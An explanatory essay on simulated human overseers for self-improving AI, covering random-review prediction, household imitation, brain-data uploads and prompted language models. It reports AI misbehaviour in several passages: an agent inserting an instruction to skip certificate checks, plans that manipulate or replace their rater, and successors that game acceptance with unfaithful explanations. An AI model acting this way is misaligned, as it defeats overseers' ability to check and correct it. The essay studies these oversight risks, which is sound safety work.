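# Simulated human overseers for self-improving AI

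## What is a simulated human overseer, and why might self-improving AI need one?

A simulated human overseer is a model of human judgement that decides, in place of a living person, whether a new version of an AI system should replace the old one. The idea comes up in discussions of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system does much of the work of making a better system, which then does the same. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. If such a process runs faster than people can check it, someone or something still has to decide which new versions are acceptable, and one candidate is a simulation of the people who would otherwise have done the checking. No single text seems to set out the whole proposal. Parts of it appear in forum exchanges, the theory of imitation learning (training a model to copy behaviour)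 and recent papers on self-improving systems.

Each system in the sequence is called a generation, and a candidate for the next generation is called a successor. The overseer is whoever or whatever decides whether to accept, change or reject a successor. A case is one such decision, including the proposed successor and the evidence about it.

### The self-improvement loop

Self-improvement is a loop of four steps: find a weakness, propose a change, evaluate it, and accept or reject it. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) has nearly the same steps, but the decision to accept or reject comes at the end of evaluation, and the fourth step is to build the accepted change into the successor.

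Their worked example is a coding agent that keeps submitting patches it has not tested. In the simplest variant, the agent finds this habit in its own record, drafts an instruction to run the tests before submitting, tries the instruction on held-out coding tasks, and keeps it if it passes. In another variant, the agent changes how it learns by revising the rule that selects its training examples, so that more of them show corrected versions of the same mistake. In the recursive variant, the agent revises the procedure it uses to revise such rules. It replaces a direct adjustment based on failure counts with a search over several candidate rules, and later rounds of improvement use the new procedure.

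Pu and colleagues write this as two equations. Let *h* be the system's policy (what it does when given a task), *B* the choices that govern how it learns, and *U* the procedure for revising those choices. *E* is new experience, *F* is feedback, *A* is the learning process under the current *B*, and *t* counts completed rounds:

hₜ₊₁ = A(hₜ, Eₜ₊₁)

(Bₜ₊₁, Uₜ₊₁) = Uₜ(Bₜ, hₜ₊₁, Fₜ₊₁)

The second line is recursive because *U* appears on both sides, meaning that the procedure for making revisions produces its own replacement. Their definition is stricter than the one given above because it excludes systems that only rewrite their prompts or training data. It still allows for human approval.

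In all three variants of the coding agent, the task objective, the acceptance criteria and the budget stay fixed, and the acceptance criteria come from outside the agent. People choose the goal before the loop starts, and they choose the tests. They may also read a proposal before anyone tries it and sign off on the result. The sign-off matters most here, because every later round builds on whatever passes it.

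Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno that shows the harm of accepting a bad change to a self-improving system. The experiment used Hyperagents, in which one agent rewrites both a second, task-performing agent and its own improvement procedure. Some of the benchmark tasks used self-signed security certificates, so the rewriting agent added a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Later agents inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless tasks they had not seen before, even after further rounds on a clean benchmark. A security engineer who read the instruction before it was accepted would probably have removed it. The argument for keeping human judgement in the loop rests on people catching such changes, which requires someone to read them.

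### Why people may drop out

One reason people may stop reading AI output is that it is produced too quickly. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, argue that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before the output exceeds what an expert could understand. They cite Anthropic's prediction that human review will become the bottleneck if staff cannot review code as fast as Claude, the company's AI model, generates it. They also quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, as saying "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". His remark is anecdotal, but Bodkin and colleagues also examined leading open-source AI projects and found that code output rose while review comments per line fell, and that code from automated accounts received comments at a far lower rate. Comments are a rough proxy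 for attention, and open projects may not resemble the inside of a frontier laboratory, but these findings are consistent with the anecdotal evidence.

The other reason is that successors may become harder to understand, however much time the reviewer has. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), the game theorist Vincent Conitzer worries that people may still approve each step but no longer understand it, and let the process run because the AI argues that it is safe. He compares this to a judge deciding on bail after an opaque program has labelled the defendant high-risk. If experienced judges already tend to defer to a simple system in a familiar setting, people will find it even harder to resist a superhuman AI that vouches for a more capable one. In the extreme case, he imagines, asking a person to decide would be like asking a dog whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey.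 Conitzer does not claim that self-improvement will go that far, and says he does not know how to argue the point either way.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes the general worry schematically as a gap between what AI systems can do and what people and institutions can evaluate, constrain and interrupt. The gap widens whenever AI capabilities grow faster than people's ability to oversee them. Sienicki and Sienicki concede that neither quantity has an agreed measure and that a widening gap does not by itself prove control inadequate, so the formula is useful as shorthand but not for making predictions.

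Speed and difficulty call for different remedies, and this bears directly on what a simulation could offer. A faster copy of a competent reviewer would deal with speed. It would do much less about difficulty, because a copy of someone who cannot follow the successor cannot follow it either, unless the copy gets more time or better tools than the original had. (This is an inference from the definitions; the works cited here do not draw it.)

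By the laboratories' own figures, people were still involved in their AI research in late 2026, though often at some distance from the work. Anthropic said in September that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, according to Campbell's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026). Bodkin and colleagues report that this figure was for August, and that the share in which AI at least collaborates was above 90%. Anthropic defines leading as completing most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves; Bodkin and colleagues observe that this definition does not require the person to understand the result. In a post titled *Research acceleration*, OpenAI claimed the same month to have reached an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks of a few days' length under human direction.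 The nearest thing to an outside check on these self-reported figures is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times possible, and staff told it that AI mostly assists researchers instead of working alone. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the estimate.

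Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI-assisted research doubles the pace of capabilities progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a 10 November filing in which Anthropic declares the threshold met, based on what it expects from future models rather than what it has observed in current ones. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), had already called it plausible that Anthropic's July models were past the company's early-warning line.

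One response is to slow self-improvement until people can keep up. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), asks in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* for legislation that includes speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. *Anthropic* (2026), an article in the Greek financial publication Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος, reports a proposed wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a frontier model to improve later ones, and a 14-day trial at Anthropic itself. Amodei presents the wait partly as a way to keep people active in development. Bodkin and colleagues would instead have independent auditors pick a piece of research and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI help. If they could not, work on that piece would stop until they could.

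Both measures keep living people in place, which causes delay. A simulated overseer is attractive because it seems to offer their judgement without that delay. Conitzer doubts that people can safely hand this work to an AI at all, but allows in a footnote that a faithful simulation of human beings might be an exception.

### Three kinds of simulated human

"Simulation" can mean several things here. Conitzer distinguishes a completely faithful simulation from a learned model of human beings. Learned models need to be divided further, because a model can learn a person's verdicts or the conduct that leads to them.

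A *verdict predictor* outputs the judgement a person would give, without reproducing how the person reaches it. It works from past cases and the person's decision on each, and extrapolates from these to new cases. It may attach a low confidence to its answer, but it cannot gather more information.

A *human imitation* is a model trained to behave as a person would, including how they reason, ask questions and work over time. Its training data must include records of the person's work as well as their decisions, such as notes, messages, requests for further tests and abandoned drafts. It can investigate a new case, although it also learned how to investigate from these records.

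*Whole brain emulation* means simulating a particular person's brain in enough detail that the simulation behaves as that person would. It requires a measurement of the brain, enough neuroscience to know which details matter, and some substitute for a body and surroundings. In principle, the emulation needs no record of the person's past verdicts and would judge a new case as the person would. Nobody can build one now, and Conitzer, who calls completely faithful simulation infeasible at present, is not certain that future AI will change that.

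Suppose generation 7 has produced a successor that beats it on every test. For each bug it fixed, generation 7 wrote out its diagnosis and the other causes it had ruled out. The successor supplies only the fix and a one-line comment. The evidence is both sets of scores and a sample of transcripts from each system. The simulators model the judgement of a reviewer who has ruled on 2,000 earlier successors. She accepted nearly all that improved on every test, and she never saw one whose explanations were shorter than its predecessor's.

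The verdict predictor will very likely accept, because its training data link rising scores to acceptance and contain nothing about how much she would mind losing the explanations. Its confidence may well be high, since this is an easy case by the measures that varied in that data. A predictor built on a large language model might do better, because such a model also contains a lot of general information about what reviewers complain about. But part of the verdict would then come from other people, and somebody would have to check whether she agrees with them.

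The human imitation can open the transcripts. If the records show that she tends to ask for reasons when an answer comes too easily, the imitation may have the successor explain ten of its fixes at length, then compare those explanations with what the successor did. It could accept the successor on condition that it goes back to giving full explanations, or reject it because it can't. But she never faced this situation, so no record shows how her habits would apply to it. The imitation could write a careful-looking memo in her style, with her usual headings, and miss the one thing that would have bothered her.

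An emulation of the overseer would do what she would do. She might refuse approval because less detailed explanations would give her less evidence for judging generation 9. She might equally be tired, look at the scores and approve, and a perfect emulation would make the same mistake.

### Coverage and fidelity

None of the reviewer's 2,000 verdicts is on a case like this one, so they lack *coverage*, the extent to which the cases with real human verdicts include the kinds of case the simulator will later face. Another 2,000 verdicts on successors with full explanations would barely improve coverage, but twenty on successors with thin explanations might improve it a good deal.

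*Fidelity* is how closely the simulator's verdicts match those the modelled person would give on the same cases. Developers can measure it by holding some of her verdicts back from training and comparing them with the predictor's. If the predictor agrees with her on 98 of 100 held-back cases, its fidelity on cases of that sort is high. That result is little evidence of its fidelity on the terse successor, because none of the 100 cases resembled it. Researchers call a difference between the cases a model trained on and those it meets in use *distribution shift*. A self-improvement loop routinely produces it because each generation is meant to differ from the last. An emulation could act without any coverage, but people would still want her real verdicts to test it against.

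Anyone who proposes a simulated overseer therefore has to say whose judgement it models. Two good reviewers could disagree about the terse successor, and the model might copy the original humans or, in a chain of simulated researchers, some later link. They must also say which cases the simulator has real human verdicts for, and how accurate it has to be, since a small error rate per decision can add up over hundreds of generations. Selection also puts pressure on the simulator, because a loop that keeps whatever it approves is in effect a search for things it will approve. Pu and colleagues cite work by Song and colleagues in which acceptance scores rose while correctness by outside measures fell. The next successor might pass where the terse one failed by writing long, fluent explanations that have little to do with how it found the fix, and the human reviewer would have seen neither successor.

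## How would a simulated person be built and put in charge of an improvement step?

Published proposals for simulating a person differ in what they record about the person and how much work they leave to living people once the model is running. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a model that predicts a reviewer's judgement, with people reviewing a small random share of cases. Michael Cohen would record a household at a keyboard, and Cole Wyeth would add brain readings. The easiest approach is to ask an existing language model what a human researcher would write. Christiano has defended his design as a check on an AI that modifies itself. Cohen and Wyeth had other uses in mind, so their designs would need some adapting before they could judge an AI's successor.

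### Predicting a reviewer's feedback

Christiano developed his scheme in a series of blog posts that the reference site Arbital also carries. Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop* describes the basic version. Whenever an AI system needs human feedback on something it is about to do, it flips a biased coin. A person receives the relevant context and gives feedback only if the coin lands heads, which might happen 0.001% of the time. This feedback may come long after the system has acted. Whichever way the coin lands, the system acts on a prediction of the feedback the person would give if it had landed heads.

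The real reviews give the predictor something definite to predict. Christiano would keep some of them because a reviewer who gets a case once a century will have forgotten what she is supposed to do, and because a weak predictor needs a steady supply of examples. A strong predictor could manage with few examples because it could use other things it had learned about her. For example, if she has asked people to be careful with some boxes, it can predict that she will object to dropping them without seeing many examples of dropped boxes.

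Because the reviewer sees so few cases, she can spend hours on a decision that the system made in seconds. The predictor then learns to match her considered verdict, which may be better than a hurried one. Christiano suggests testing this by recording the context of some decisions, having people deliberate on them at length, and checking whether the AI or a person deciding on the spot better predicts their conclusions. He argues that with a strong predictor, any remaining failure is either a prediction error or a mistake that human oversight would also have missed.

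A more elaborate version, in Arbital's *Steps towards safe AI from online learning*, lets the reviewer judge answers that he could not judge alone. Christiano calls the reviewer Hugh and the learning algorithm Predict. Predict receives a question and produces an answer, and Hugh's score for that answer lies between −1 and 1. A log holds past questions, answers and scores, and training pushes Predict towards the highest total score. Christiano then defines a ladder of answering systems:

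Answerₙ(Q) = Predict((n, Q))

*Q* is the question and *n* is the number of levels of sub-questions available below it. People put their questions to the top level, *m*. With some probability, a question triggers a review:

1. Hugh sees the question and the answer from level *m*.
2. He puts whatever sub-questions he likes to level *m* − 1.
3. He scores the original answer, and half the time the score goes into the log.
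4. The procedure picks one of his sub-questions at random and reviews the answer to it in the same way, one level down.

At level 0, Hugh has no help. The AI's decision rule is to do whatever Hugh at the top level says when asked, "What should the AI do?"

Suppose the question is whether a successor with very short explanations should replace generation 7, and the top-level answer is yes. Hugh might ask which tasks the successor did worse on, and whether its explanations match what it did. He scores the "yes" after reading the replies, and one of those replies may be reviewed next. Over many reviews, Predict learns both what Hugh approves of and what kind of help he finds useful. But this version of Predict looks for answers that will score well, whereas the basic version only forecasts feedback, so training favours answers Hugh will like, whether or not they are right.

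Christiano describes the approach as very lightweight and says its success depends mostly on how the overseers behave. He leaves open whether the chain of AI helpers ever reaches something simple enough for a person to evaluate. He also worries about delayed scores. Hugh may want to see how a plan turns out before scoring it, such as whether a building stands up. The longer he waits, the more a plan can gain by interfering with him, for instance by replacing him with a more agreeable rater. This would be a serious problem with successors, because the harm from a bad one may appear only after it has helped design the next.

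One precaution is to have another AI help Hugh check early on that a plan will leave his judgement intact. Another is to give honest plans nearly the maximum score and manipulative plans a very low score if they are detected. For example, an honest plan could score 1 − ε, an undetected manipulation 1 and a detected one −1. If the chance of detection is *q*, manipulation scores 1 − 2*q* on average, which is more than the honest plan scores only when *q* is below ε/2. With an honest score of 0.98, a 1% chance of detection removes the advantage.

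### What random review costs and what it catches

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written a lot about the philosophical side of AI safety, questioned how many resources this would take in the comments under his essay *Three Approaches to “Friendliness”*. If an AI invented a modification to itself, a careless overseer might approve it immediately, while a careful one would ask for an explanation he could understand of why it was safe. Dai thought that producing the explanation and waiting for the overseer to work through it could easily take more resources than inventing the modification.

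Christiano replied in the comments that the overseer would need to ask very rarely. He had first suggested reviewing 1% of cases, and at that rate a review costing 100 times as much as the project would double the average bill. At one case in 10,000, the addition is small:

1/10,000 × 100 = 0.01, or 1% of the cost of the project

A project that happens to be selected bears the full expense of the review, but the average expense across projects rises by only 1%. Other AIs could also do the early stages of the evaluation. Christiano thought delay would be a bigger problem than expense if the world was moving fast.

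Dai still objected that even when nobody asks for an explanation, the AI has to predict what the overseer would conclude, which means modelling him and all the helpers he might consult. Christiano thought this unnecessary, because the AI can usually take an action that is good by ordinary standards and work out how to defend it only if a review comes. Beforehand, it only needs to know that there is no decisive argument against the action. This reply works only if an AI can justify good plans to a person, and Christiano agreed that whether it can is a key question. If the best successor is good for reasons that no overseer could follow, rare reviews still take little effort overall, but the system can't choose that successor without risking a low score.

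Dai also thought that modelling the overseer would take superhuman ability. A human assistant can ask what he would think in his boss's place, but an AI without a similar mind would have to build the boss's philosophical abilities from scratch. Christiano argued that even if Dai worked for a superintelligent alien with quite different values, he could do the job tolerably well by avoiding anything the alien would find terrible and leaving it in control. Dai agreed that this would work while he was less intelligent than the alien. But if the alien came to trust him and upgraded his mind, he might become confident in a slightly wrong model of its values and act on it, with disastrous results, so his good behaviour before the upgrade would be poor evidence of what he would do afterwards.

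That is very close to the situation of a self-improving AI. Christiano answered that a slightly less capable version should usually be able to notice such a flaw before the more capable version could exploit it. An AI that foresees a possible catastrophe can also choose the cautious option and justify it to the overseer, who would rather lose some time than risk disaster. Dai remained sceptical of theoretical assurances about systems with that much computing power. Christiano's argument is more convincing when improvement comes in small steps, because it relies on each version understanding the next.

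Unlike a fixed set of training cases, randomly reviewed cases are a fair sample of all the cases, including new kinds as they turn up. As Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* explains, they are chosen after the system has made its decision, and the system can't predict which ones will be chosen. If the predictor does well on the sample, it must be doing well in use.

This is a guarantee about averages. Suppose a system makes a million decisions and gets 1% of them wrong. If people review one decision in 10,000, they examine 100 and can expect to find one error. Even finding no errors would leave some doubt, since a system with a 3% error rate would pass all 100 reviews about one time in 20. That may be acceptable if the decisions are small and people can reverse them.

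Accepting a successor may be irreversible, and there may not be many acceptances to sample from. In a sequence of 50 generations, the chance that even one acceptance gets a real review is about 0.5%. A bad successor could then take over the design of the next one, and Christiano himself says that all oversight requires the overseen system to go along with it. In the basic version, feedback may arrive after the replacement. The version with Hugh holds the answer back until the review is over, but his score goes into a log and does not automatically stop the replacement. Developers could review every acceptance and keep random checks for the smaller decisions in between, but at 100 times the cost of the project, the overhead would be 10,000% instead of 1%, and the delay would return. (The posts do not make this calculation.)

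Larger penalties could make rare checks deter more. *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* proposes a penalty inversely proportional to the chance of detection. If a forbidden action gains *g*, the chance of detection is *p* and the penalty is *k/p*, the expected result is *g* − *k*, which is negative whenever *k* is larger than *g*. At one check in 10,000, the penalty for an action worth 1 point has to exceed 10,000 points, far outside Hugh's scale. A penalty also deters only actions that the agent can identify as forbidden, so it would not prevent unintentional errors in predicting the reviewer. Nor would it deter a successor that further training could not reach, because the successor would lose nothing.

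### Christiano's version without live review

Christiano had earlier proposed a simulated person who would need no living reviewers. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) tried to specify an AI's goal by describing a process that would work the goal out, a general approach that the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls indirect normativity. The inputs are data about a person, including brain images. A brute-force search, which exists only as a mathematical definition, finds a model that explains the data. The definition then places the modelled person in a hypothetical environment with unlimited computing power, where she can think for as long as she needs and create colleagues to help her. The process outputs a number, and the AI's goal is to maximize that number.

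The AI does not have to run any of this. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares the definition to "the number of primes less than 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰", which is easy to state and very hard to calculate. The hope is that an AI could form reasonable beliefs about the result without calculating it, just as we can guess that the process wouldn't favour torture. The same essay objects that any mathematical model of a brain will be wrong in some respects.

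One commenter in *formalizing value extrapolation*, a discussion of the proposal, imagined replacing the brain images in the definition with a cryptographic hash, a short code from which nobody can practically recover the images. The search would still find the same person and the goal would be unchanged, but the AI could no longer learn from the definition alone that torture is bad. Its early good behaviour therefore depends on other evidence about people. Another objection was that building a whole society without letting her own values drift is far too much for the first simulated person to do alone. Christiano did not think the scheme was an adequate solution to AI control. He claimed only that, to his knowledge, it was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions.

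The 2012 version has no separate decision about whether to accept an improvement step. The AI would approve whatever successor seemed likely to raise the number, and if it had misjudged what the simulated person would want, it would have no sample of real verdicts to correct the mistake.

### Recording a household

In *Just Imitate Humans?* (2019), Michael Cohen asks whether imitations of people, running fast and in large numbers, could stop anyone from building dangerous AI. To collect the data, he would put a group of people in a house with a computer, show them images, videos and audio files, and let them type responses. What they type counts as their actions, and everything between one action and the next as an observation. He wants them to be happy people who earnestly try to follow instructions, presumably because the model will pick up their attitude to the work.

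From this record Cohen would infer the household's policy, here a probability for each action given everything that has happened so far. He starts from a set of candidate policies, each with a prior probability, and chooses the maximum a posteriori estimate, the candidate that is most probable given the data. In symbols, it is the policy π with the largest value of

w(π) × π(a₁ | h₁) × π(a₂ | h₂) × … × π(aₙ | hₙ)

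where *w*(π) is the prior probability, *aₜ* is the household's action at step *t*, and *hₜ* is everything that came before it.

Suppose two candidates remain and they differ only in how they treat successors with short explanations. The first accepts them 90% of the time and has a prior of 0.8. The second accepts them 50% of the time and has a prior of 0.2. If the household sees five such successors and accepts two, the first candidate scores 0.8 × 0.9² × 0.1³, or about 0.0006, and the second wins with 0.2 × 0.5⁵, or about 0.006. If the household never sees such a successor, the data can't distinguish the candidates, and the first wins because its prior is higher.

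Once the developers are satisfied with the estimate, they freeze it. A frozen policy runs quickly because the computer no longer has to track competing hypotheses, and Cohen would speed it up further with a prior that favours fast programs. The developers can then make many copies. At 1,000 times human speed, a review that took the household two days would take under three minutes. In the comments, Cohen imagines the copies working in a flexible management hierarchy, in which some decide how to divide resources and who reports to whom. If this organisation acted as an overseer, one copy could read transcripts while another designed further tests, and a third could then type the verdict.

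Cohen's main caveat is that the description assumes unlimited computation and a set of candidate policies that includes the true one. A real project would need approximations, and people dispute whether these would still behave like the household in unfamiliar cases. It seems right to Cohen that a policy frozen after enough data would be safe, and he invites other people's intuitions.

One commenter doubted that the imitations would be ready in time. The commenter argued that an AI pursuing a goal can model people only as accurately as the goal requires, whereas an imitator must also learn their quirks and typical errors, because nobody knows which of these can safely be left out. Cohen replied that an imitator has to predict people only in situations they will actually face, while a capable goal-seeking AI must also consider what they would do in situations that never arise. He conceded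 that a goal-seeking system needs to model people much less for chess, and to some extent for driving. But an AI that could take over the world would have to understand how people reason strategically and how it could fool them. He suspected that this was their real disagreement.

They argued about which technology would come first. A simulated overseer has to come first to be useful, because if AI systems can redesign themselves before anyone can imitate a good reviewer, the self-improvement loop may start without one. AI coding and research tools have advanced a long way since 2019, often with little modelling of any particular person, which gives the commenter's side some support.

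### Learning a person from brain data

Wyeth's plan, in *Alignment as uploading with more steps* (2025), starts from the idea that a fast emulation of your own brain would probably be on your side. He calls this *upload sufficiency*. The weak form is that a typical emulation cares at least a little about its original, and the strong form is that near-perfect alignment between the two is possible. Wyeth is confident of the weak form and thinks the strong form approximately holds for some people but not others. Even then, the emulation would tend to drift from the original over time unless someone acted to prevent it.

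*Upload necessity* is the claim that other methods will not work, or at least not easily. Weak necessity is the claim that it is very difficult in practice to build a smarter agent aligned with a typical person without basing it on an emulation of her, explicitly or otherwise. Strong necessity is the claim that a perfectly aligned successor has to be an emulation. Wyeth finds even the strong version fairly plausible. He considers an AI that learns what a person wants by interacting with her and consults its model of her before acting. As its tasks became more varied, the model would have to become more detailed, until it was an emulation. If he is right, Christiano's predictor would also have to become something like an emulation of Hugh to stay accurate over enough kinds of successor.

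Dai objected in the comments that the need for an emulation depends on a disputed view of ethics. If there are facts about how to turn a person's confused values into definite ones, her emulation may be no better than she is at discovering those facts, and a perfect successor might have to be something else. Wyeth answered that his plan doesn't depend on settling this, since emulations would have plenty of time to work on it once the immediate danger had passed.

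If no brain scanner were good enough for an upload, Wyeth would train a model to predict a person's actions. He takes seriously a warning from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the AI safety field, that predicting someone can require more intelligence than being that person. A simulation of a reviewer only has to produce one plausible action at a time, but a predictor must give good probabilities for all her possible actions, because training scores it on the probability it gave to the one she took. Yudkowsky compares the predictor to an alien actress who has to be smarter than the character she plays. Training might therefore produce a model smarter than the reviewer, with no guarantee that it would act like her in new situations.

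Wyeth accepts the argument but suggests a way around it. Predicting an agent is no harder than simulating it when its next action is certain, so he would make the person easier to predict by giving the model rich data from her brain and body as well as the record of her behaviour.

Very fresh brain data would make the task too easy. If a recording comes from just before a reviewer types "reject", the model can learn to detect a decision that she has already made. Wyeth's remedy is to supply increasingly outdated recordings as training goes on. The gap might grow from a second to a minute and then to an hour, and the model would have to reproduce more and more of the thinking in between. (The intervals are only an illustration.)

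He also insists on training the model from scratch, because a large language model already has abilities that the person lacks. A new model probably wouldn't start out much smarter than she is, even if the other precautions failed.

Wyeth later added a note about what he considers the biggest obstacle. The data given to the model must *screen off* the outside world, which means that once the model has those data, knowing anything else about the world would not improve its prediction of what she does. Suppose a colleague walks in and mentions a security flaw, and the reviewer rejects the successor. A brain recording from an hour earlier contains nothing about the visit. Unless the model also receives what she heard, it has to learn to predict the colleague, and perhaps whatever led the colleague to the flaw. Learning would have to take place in a very carefully constructed environment, and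 Wyeth isn't sure how hard that would be. Ageing the recordings seems to make it harder, because more can happen in the gap. (This last step is an inference from his description.)

Another commenter suggested training an AI to predict the whole environment, including people, and then extracting the part that represents the person. Developers could keep this model up to date as the person changed. Wyeth thought this might work but would be technically harder than pure imitation.

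A finished emulation could run faster on more computing power. In the comments, Wyeth mentions that it could use just 20 seconds of emulated time to warn the living person that she will soon regret a step in her reasoning. A full review would take longer and would probably need much more computing power than the systems it was judging, since he expects pure imitation to fall further behind conventional training as computing power grows. His plan therefore works best if the world can pause more dangerous kinds of AI. Otherwise the emulations would have to learn how to improve themselves safely, which Wyeth considers very hard. The emulation also needs to keep learning as it works, so unlike Cohen, he can't freeze the finished model.

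### Asking a language model what a researcher would write

Someone else replied to Wyeth that he and some friends already make approximate uploads of people by giving a language model a very long prompt about each person, and that the results are surprisingly good for the resources they had. Wyeth doubted that even a large model fine-tuned on a person's data would act like that person in new situations, and he expected prompting to do worse.

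Alignment researchers have nevertheless discussed using the same method to speed up their own work. A general language model learns by predicting text, so one could give it the heading of an article by a respected researcher, dated some years ahead, and have it write the rest. The article might contain ideas that nobody has had yet. At best, the method would do about as well as the researcher herself, but sooner. To use the model as an overseer, developers would give it the evidence about a successor, followed by the opening line of a review in the researcher's name, and act on the verdict at the end of the completed review.

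The model only predicts what text is likely to follow the prompt, given everything in its training data about how the world is going. It does not simulate a person working quietly for years. If AI is likely to have taken over by the date in the heading, the likely author of an article under the researcher's name may be an AI pretending to be her. A more accurate predictor would better reproduce that AI's writing, including anything in it meant to help bring the takeover about.

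Let *T* be the chance of a takeover before the date. Let *f* be the number of articles that an AI would then publish in her name for each one she would otherwise have written herself. The share of such articles with an AI author is

T*f* / (T*f* + 1 − T)

If the model assigns a 1 in 32 chance to humanity avoiding a takeover by 2050, and *f* is 0.1, the share is about 76%. If the date is next year and the chance of takeover is 1%, the share is about 0.1%. These numbers are invented, but they show why short steps are safer. Users could ask for research from the near future and check it for warnings before asking for research from later dates.

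Developers might instead alter the model's internal workings so that its text assumes a world in which AI never takes over, rather than adding a clue that this is so. But if the model gives that world a one-in-a-million chance, the most likely versions may be ones in which a nuclear war or an asteroid ended AI research, and probably her research too. Another suggestion is to simulate the same short period repeatedly. Each time, the researcher would wake on nearly the same date with no memory of earlier rounds, but with all her written notes. The developers would occasionally compare the simulation with the real researcher.

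Verdicts on successors would usually carry today's date, so the risk of predicting a future AI's writing instead of the reviewer's is smaller here than in long-range research. A milder form of this problem may already exist where reviewers draft their reports with an AI's help, because a model that predicts the next report is then partly predicting the AI's writing. The developers would need text that they knew the reviewer had written herself, and a way to make the model produce more writing of that kind.

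The main practical differences between the four designs are these:

| Design | Data needed | Speed | What is frozen | Where real people still intervene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's random review | Scores from real reviews, plus general information about the reviewer | Immediate for predicted verdicts; hours or longer for real reviews | Nothing; the predictor keeps learning from new reviews | In a small random share of cases, sometimes after the decision |
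| Cohen's household | A long record of what people saw and what they typed | Much faster than people, with many copies at once | The whole policy, once the developers are satisfied | In supplying the data and deciding when to freeze; afterwards they set the copies' tasks |
| Wyeth's learned upload | Behaviour, brain and body data, and a record complete enough to screen off the outside world | Rises with computing power, but at a high cost | Nothing permanently; the emulation must go on learning | In the controlled training environment, and later as a reference to limit drift |
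| Prompting a text predictor | A large body of existing text, plus the case or research question | As fast as the model can write | Usually the model itself; only the prompt changes | In writing prompts, reading the output and comparing it with the real researcher |

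## Should the simulator model the original humans or earlier generations?

A simulated overseer has to copy somebody's judgement. Developers could keep modelling the people who reviewed the first generation of a self-improving AI for as long as the loop runs, though by the thirtieth generation those people may have little in common with the current reviewers. Developers could instead model the previous generation, meaning either the previous AI itself or the people and AI systems who worked together at that stage, or they could consult models from several stages at once. No published text seems to compare these options directly, so the case for and against each is partly inference. The closest discussion is a 2025 exchange between Josh Clymer, an AI safety researcher, and several critics, about a simulated researcher who builds a version of himself that can work for longer.

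### Keeping the original humans

The main reason to keep modelling the original reviewers is that standards can slip without anyone deciding to lower them. Suppose each generation explains its work in 10% fewer words than the one before, and an overseer used to the current length never objects to a 10% cut. After 20 generations, the explanations are 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, of their original length, although no overseer approved a cut of more than 10%. A model of the human who reviewed generation 7 would compare generation 27's explanations with the much longer ones she was used to, and would be far more likely to object.

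Her model might also fail to understand generation 27 at all, because the design could depend on ideas that nobody had in her day. It can then either reject whatever it doesn't understand, which stops the loop, or rely on a later AI to explain the design, which gives that AI a large influence on the decision.

One of Clymer's critics described a small version of this problem. The critic often has a weaker language model write instructions for a stronger one, and the stronger model responds with questions about the task that neither the critic nor the weaker model had considered. The weaker model can't answer them reliably. People often can't either, because they have never had to decide what they want in that much detail. Intermediate models could simplify each question until a person can follow it, but the critic expects every translation to lose some of the meaning, as happens when a proposal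 passes through several layers of management on its way to a board.

More time would help with some of this. Clymer imagines a developer that simulates particular members of its safety team and has them run thousands of experiments, equivalent to several years' work, before advising on whether a new AI system should take over. He argues that if the simulations are faithful, the developer should accept their advice, because the real team could not have done better by spending those years itself. This argument covers whatever the team could learn in a few years, but not a successor that the team could never have understood. The simulated researchers will also have changed their minds about some things by then, so the developer has to decide whether "the original humans" are the people it hired or the people they would become.

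Simulating the original humans also preserves their mistakes. In *All of Eliezer Yudkowsky's Comments + Replies*, from the forum LessWrong, Yudkowsky posed this problem to Clymer using the example of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Suppose that in 2020 Open Philanthropy wanted an AI that would say honestly whether the organisation's forecast of human-level AI around 2050 was groundless. It can train the AI only on its own material, and whenever it holds an essay contest for criticism of its views, the judges give the prize to someone who reassures them that AI is even less dangerous than they had thought. Yudkowsky asked how training on those judges' verdicts could produce an AI with better opinions than theirs. He accepted that machine learning can turn an ability to check answers into an ability to produce them, but these judges cannot check the answers.

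Another commenter thought the example unfair, since the forecast had put the chance of human-level AI before 2036 at 15%. But the puzzle doesn't depend on whether that forecast was wrong. A verdict predictor trained on the judges would award the prize to the same reassuring essays for as long as anyone used it.

### Modelling the previous generation

Generation 29 is much better placed than the original reviewer to understand generation 30. It probably did most of the design work, and it has recent experience of how such systems fail. If people still review successors with generation 29's help, their verdicts also cover recent systems, whereas the original reviewer's verdicts stop at generation 7.

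But generation 29 would be judging its own work, by standards that only generation 28 had checked. If those standards have slipped, nothing in the arrangement would correct them. Modelling a mixed team of people and AI looks safer, but the reviewers may habitually follow the AI's advice, and a model trained on their joint verdicts would then mostly learn that advice and little of the people's own judgement. Developers could reduce this risk by recording what the people thought before they saw the AI's opinion and modelling those first impressions, but they would lose some of the understanding that the AI contributed.

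### Clymer's chain of simulated researchers

In Clymer's proposal, every simulation imitates the original person, but each one builds the next. The first AI system simulates a top researcher (Clymer's example is Yudkowsky) working for three months. That simulation builds one of the same researcher working for six months, and later simulations cover 12 months, then 24, and eventually many decades. People need to build and check only the first simulation.

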